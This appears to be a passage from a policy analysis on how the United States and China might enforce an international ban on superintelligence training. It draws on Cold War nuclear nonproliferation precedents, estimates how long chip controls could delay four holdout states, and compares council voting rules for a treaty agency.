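After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, some headlines announced an agreement on "minimum guardrails". The phrase comes from an NBC interview, quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), in which Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. A Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), likewise says only that they agreed guardrails were good. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI,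 according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The most specific result is an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). President Biden and Xi made a similar pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024, but neither pledge limits what AI systems anyone may train.

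Bessent also said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The United States had tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the H200 is still the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy. The MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales between parties, so the US government would have to reverse a policy it is still tightening.

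The dialogue and the incident channel might grow into the information-sharing that Scher and colleagues propose as a first step towards a ban. But neither government has offered to limit training, register its chips or admit inspectors. Their next chance to do so is a meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they will also have to deal with a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

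### How the United States and the Soviet Union restrained their allies

The closest precedent for two rivals restraining everyone else is the Cold War effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described it in 2015 as collusion between the superpowers. Each wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, including its own allies, who would need its protection less if they had one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let each restrain its allies knowing that the other would do the same.

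West Germany was the hardest case. In the early 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, partly to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this. The United States dropped the plan, and in August 1967 it and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT. West Germany signed in 1969. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that it gave way because the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection.

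The United States used similar pressure in Asia. South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium in 1976, after American officials threatened to block financing for a power reactor and to review the whole alliance. Taiwan, which depended on Washington for its survival, promised that year to stop similar work but continued in secret for more than a decade. Its programme ended only in 1988, after the deputy head of its nuclear research institute, a CIA informant, fled to the United States.

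The superpowers also shared intelligence. In August 1977 Soviet officials warned the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellite images confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa went on to build six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. In the 1980s American and Soviet officials met about twice a year to discuss the spread of nuclear weapons, even though President Reagan was calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire". So the United States and China would not need friendly relations to run a ban.

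The system failed when a superpower needed the country it was supposed to restrain. President Kennedy pressed Israel hard for inspections of its reactor at Dimona, but in 1969 President Nixon apparently agreed to tolerate an Israeli arsenal as long as Israel did not test or announce it. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because of the country's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghan rebels, and in 1981 it offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. From 1985 American law required the president to certify every year that Pakistan had no bomb, and presidents did so until 1990, by which time Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

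In the two decades after the NPT opened for signature in 1968, India, South Africa and Pakistan all became able to build nuclear weapons. That is a good record for a nuclear treaty, but MIRI would regard even one such failure as fatal to a ban on superintelligence. The superpowers also had a selfish reason to cooperate, because keeping nuclear weapons from others preserved their own advantage. A superintelligence ban would not give them this incentive, because they would have to give up the technology too.

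### Four possible holdouts

The next table applies the coalition's tools to four states, assuming that the United States, China and their allies all take part. The time bought is how long each state would need before it could match, in a single year, a training run that takes 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. A run of 10^28 FLOP is about 20 times the earlier estimate for a frontier run.

Such a run would take about 800,000 H100s for a year. The lower figure in each range is based on the state's training methods improving threefold a year, and the higher one on their improving 1.5-fold. Both are based on the state getting no more chips and none of its chips failing. The chip counts are also assumptions, and those for Russia and North Korea are little more than guesses.

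| Holdout | H100-equivalents | What would work best | What would probably fail | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf state hosting foreign firms | 100,000 | Withdrawal of foreign suppliers, cloud companies and engineers | Financial pressure, waiting for chips to wear out | 2–5 years |
| India | 60,000 | Supervised chips, export markets and a council seat | Long sanctions, travel controls | 2–6 years |
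| Russia | 10,000 | A Chinese ban on chip shipments | Western sanctions, UN orders, force | 4–11 years |
| North Korea | 1,000 | Chinese border checks | Rewards, wider sanctions, force | 6–16 years |

The Gulf state would be the easiest to pressure and the quickest to become dangerous. Saudi Arabia, for example, buys many of its weapons from the United States and sells more oil to China than to any other country. But if the Saudi government seized 100,000 H100-equivalents before American cloud companies could switch them off, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about ten months. If that were enough for superintelligence, the coalition would have gained almost no time. It would do much better to limit how many chips reach the Gulf.

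India's government-backed stock is roughly 60,000 chips, counting all of them as H100s. India also has plenty of engineers who could use them, including many who work at American companies and have a right to go home. It would hate to take orders from a council on which China had a veto, especially since Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in a border clash in 2020. The coalition would do best to offer India a real say and access to supervised chips, and to cut off its software exports if it refused. Sanctions would probably fade, as they did after India's 1998 nuclear tests.

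Western countries have little economic pressure left to apply to Russia. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions already stop most of its businesses from trading with the West, as The Korea Times notes. Since 2022, foreign chips have reached Russia mostly through China and Hong Kong, so the Chinese government could do more to stop them than all Western governments combined. Russia could veto any UN order. An attack on its data centres is almost unthinkable because it has more than 5,000 nuclear warheads (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

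Restraining North Korea would also depend on China, which could search cargo for chips. Nothing in North Korea's nuclear history suggests that money or aid would persuade it to give up a weapon it wanted. The estimate of 6–16 years covers only models it trains itself, not any its hackers might steal.

Holdouts could also help each other. Indian engineers who moved to a Gulf data centre, for instance, would make up for the host's main weakness, a shortage of engineers.

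Chip controls account for most of the delay in all four cases. On these assumptions, the United States and China could probably hold each state back for at least two years, and Russia or North Korea for perhaps a decade. But the estimates for Russia and North Korea depend on Chinese enforcement. If China secretly supplied either of them, the delay could shrink to the time it took to install the new chips.

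### What could split the two leaders

A holdout with a friend in the coalition would be the hardest to restrain, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of protecting one. ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) reports that American and European officials have already accused China and Russia of giving Iran satellite images and other intelligence during its war with the United States, which China and Russia deny. China would have similar worries about a Gulf data centre full of American engineers. Saudi Arabia also played the two powers off against each other in the 1980s, when it secretly bought ballistic missiles from China while relying on American protection.

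The two governments could reduce this suspicion by jointly inspecting foreign-owned data centres in non-participating countries, with the host's consent. They could also agree in advance that each would take the lead with its own partners, China with Russia and North Korea, and the United States with India and the Gulf. This copies the Cold War division of labour, but it would also make each superpower responsible for the countries it is most tempted to protect.

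The two countries would also bear unequal burdens. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, so the United States would give up much more by stopping. China would have to do most of the unpleasant enforcement, against two nuclear-armed neighbours that it regards as useful partners. Either government could conclude that it was doing more than its share.

China has resisted American proposals to limit nuclear weapons because it has only about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia. A training limit would avoid part of this objection, since the same limit would apply to everyone. But the United States would still have about seven times as many AI chips as China, so China would probably ask for a limit on chips too.

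A change of government might be the biggest risk. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to Ng, but a ban would have to outlast both men. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his party has just lost control of Congress. The leading Senate Democrat, Chuck Schumer, called Trump's joint meeting with Xi and Putin a betrayal. An informal understanding on AI between the presidents would probably not survive a successor who saw it as a betrayal too.

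A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate would be harder to abandon, though a president could still try to withdraw from it. The ban would be more durable if its inspectors had a guaranteed budget and American companies had already switched their clusters to permitted work. A new president would then have to undo those arrangements before restarting the race. China could also change course under a new leader, and nobody knows who will succeed Xi, who is 73.

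### Whether two countries should rule the rest

Many governments would resent an agreement that two countries wrote and enforced against everyone else. Reaction to the Shenzhen summit suggests how they might respond. The declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin defended the immunity of state officials in international courts. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, told Reuters. European leaders rejected a "Yalta 2.0" for Ukraine (Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026)). The phrase refers to the 1945 conference where the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled much of Europe's future.

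Even China does not publicly defend a two-country arrangement. When asked in September whether China's AI dialogue with the United States was enough for global governance, a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

There is a reasonable case for letting the United States and China lead, since they hold most of the chips. But enforcement also depends on Malaysian customs officers, Dutch engineers and banks in Dubai. Their governments would be asked to give up trade, and possibly to support an attack, based on evidence they had no right to see. They would be more likely to cooperate if they had helped make the decision.

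The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes a wider council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats, and all parties would elect ten more members for two-year terms, with those ten seats spread fairly across the world's regions. Each council member would have one vote, with no vetoes, and most decisions would need a simple majority. All parties would also meet at least once a year to adopt the budget and set overall policy.

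With all 15 members present, eight votes could send inspectors into an American data centre despite American objections. Neither superpower could protect a friendly government that had joined the treaty and was cheating, as either could under the MIRI draft. The wider council would give some outsiders a better reason to join, although outsiders would have no vote. India might still be unhappy, because France and Britain would have permanent seats while India, with about ten times their combined population, would have to stand for election.

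Washington and Beijing might refuse to join a body that could outvote them, and majority rule could also weaken the ban. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the agency's director change the training limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but a change lasting more than 30 days needs the council's approval. If the members can't reach consensus, a simple majority is enough, so eight governments that wanted to train larger models could vote to raise the limit.

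A better council would make it easy to tighten the rules and hard to loosen them. A simple majority could order an inspection, and no member could veto it, even to protect itself or an ally. Raising the training limit would take two-thirds of the members, including both the United States and China, so either country could stop the others from restarting the race.
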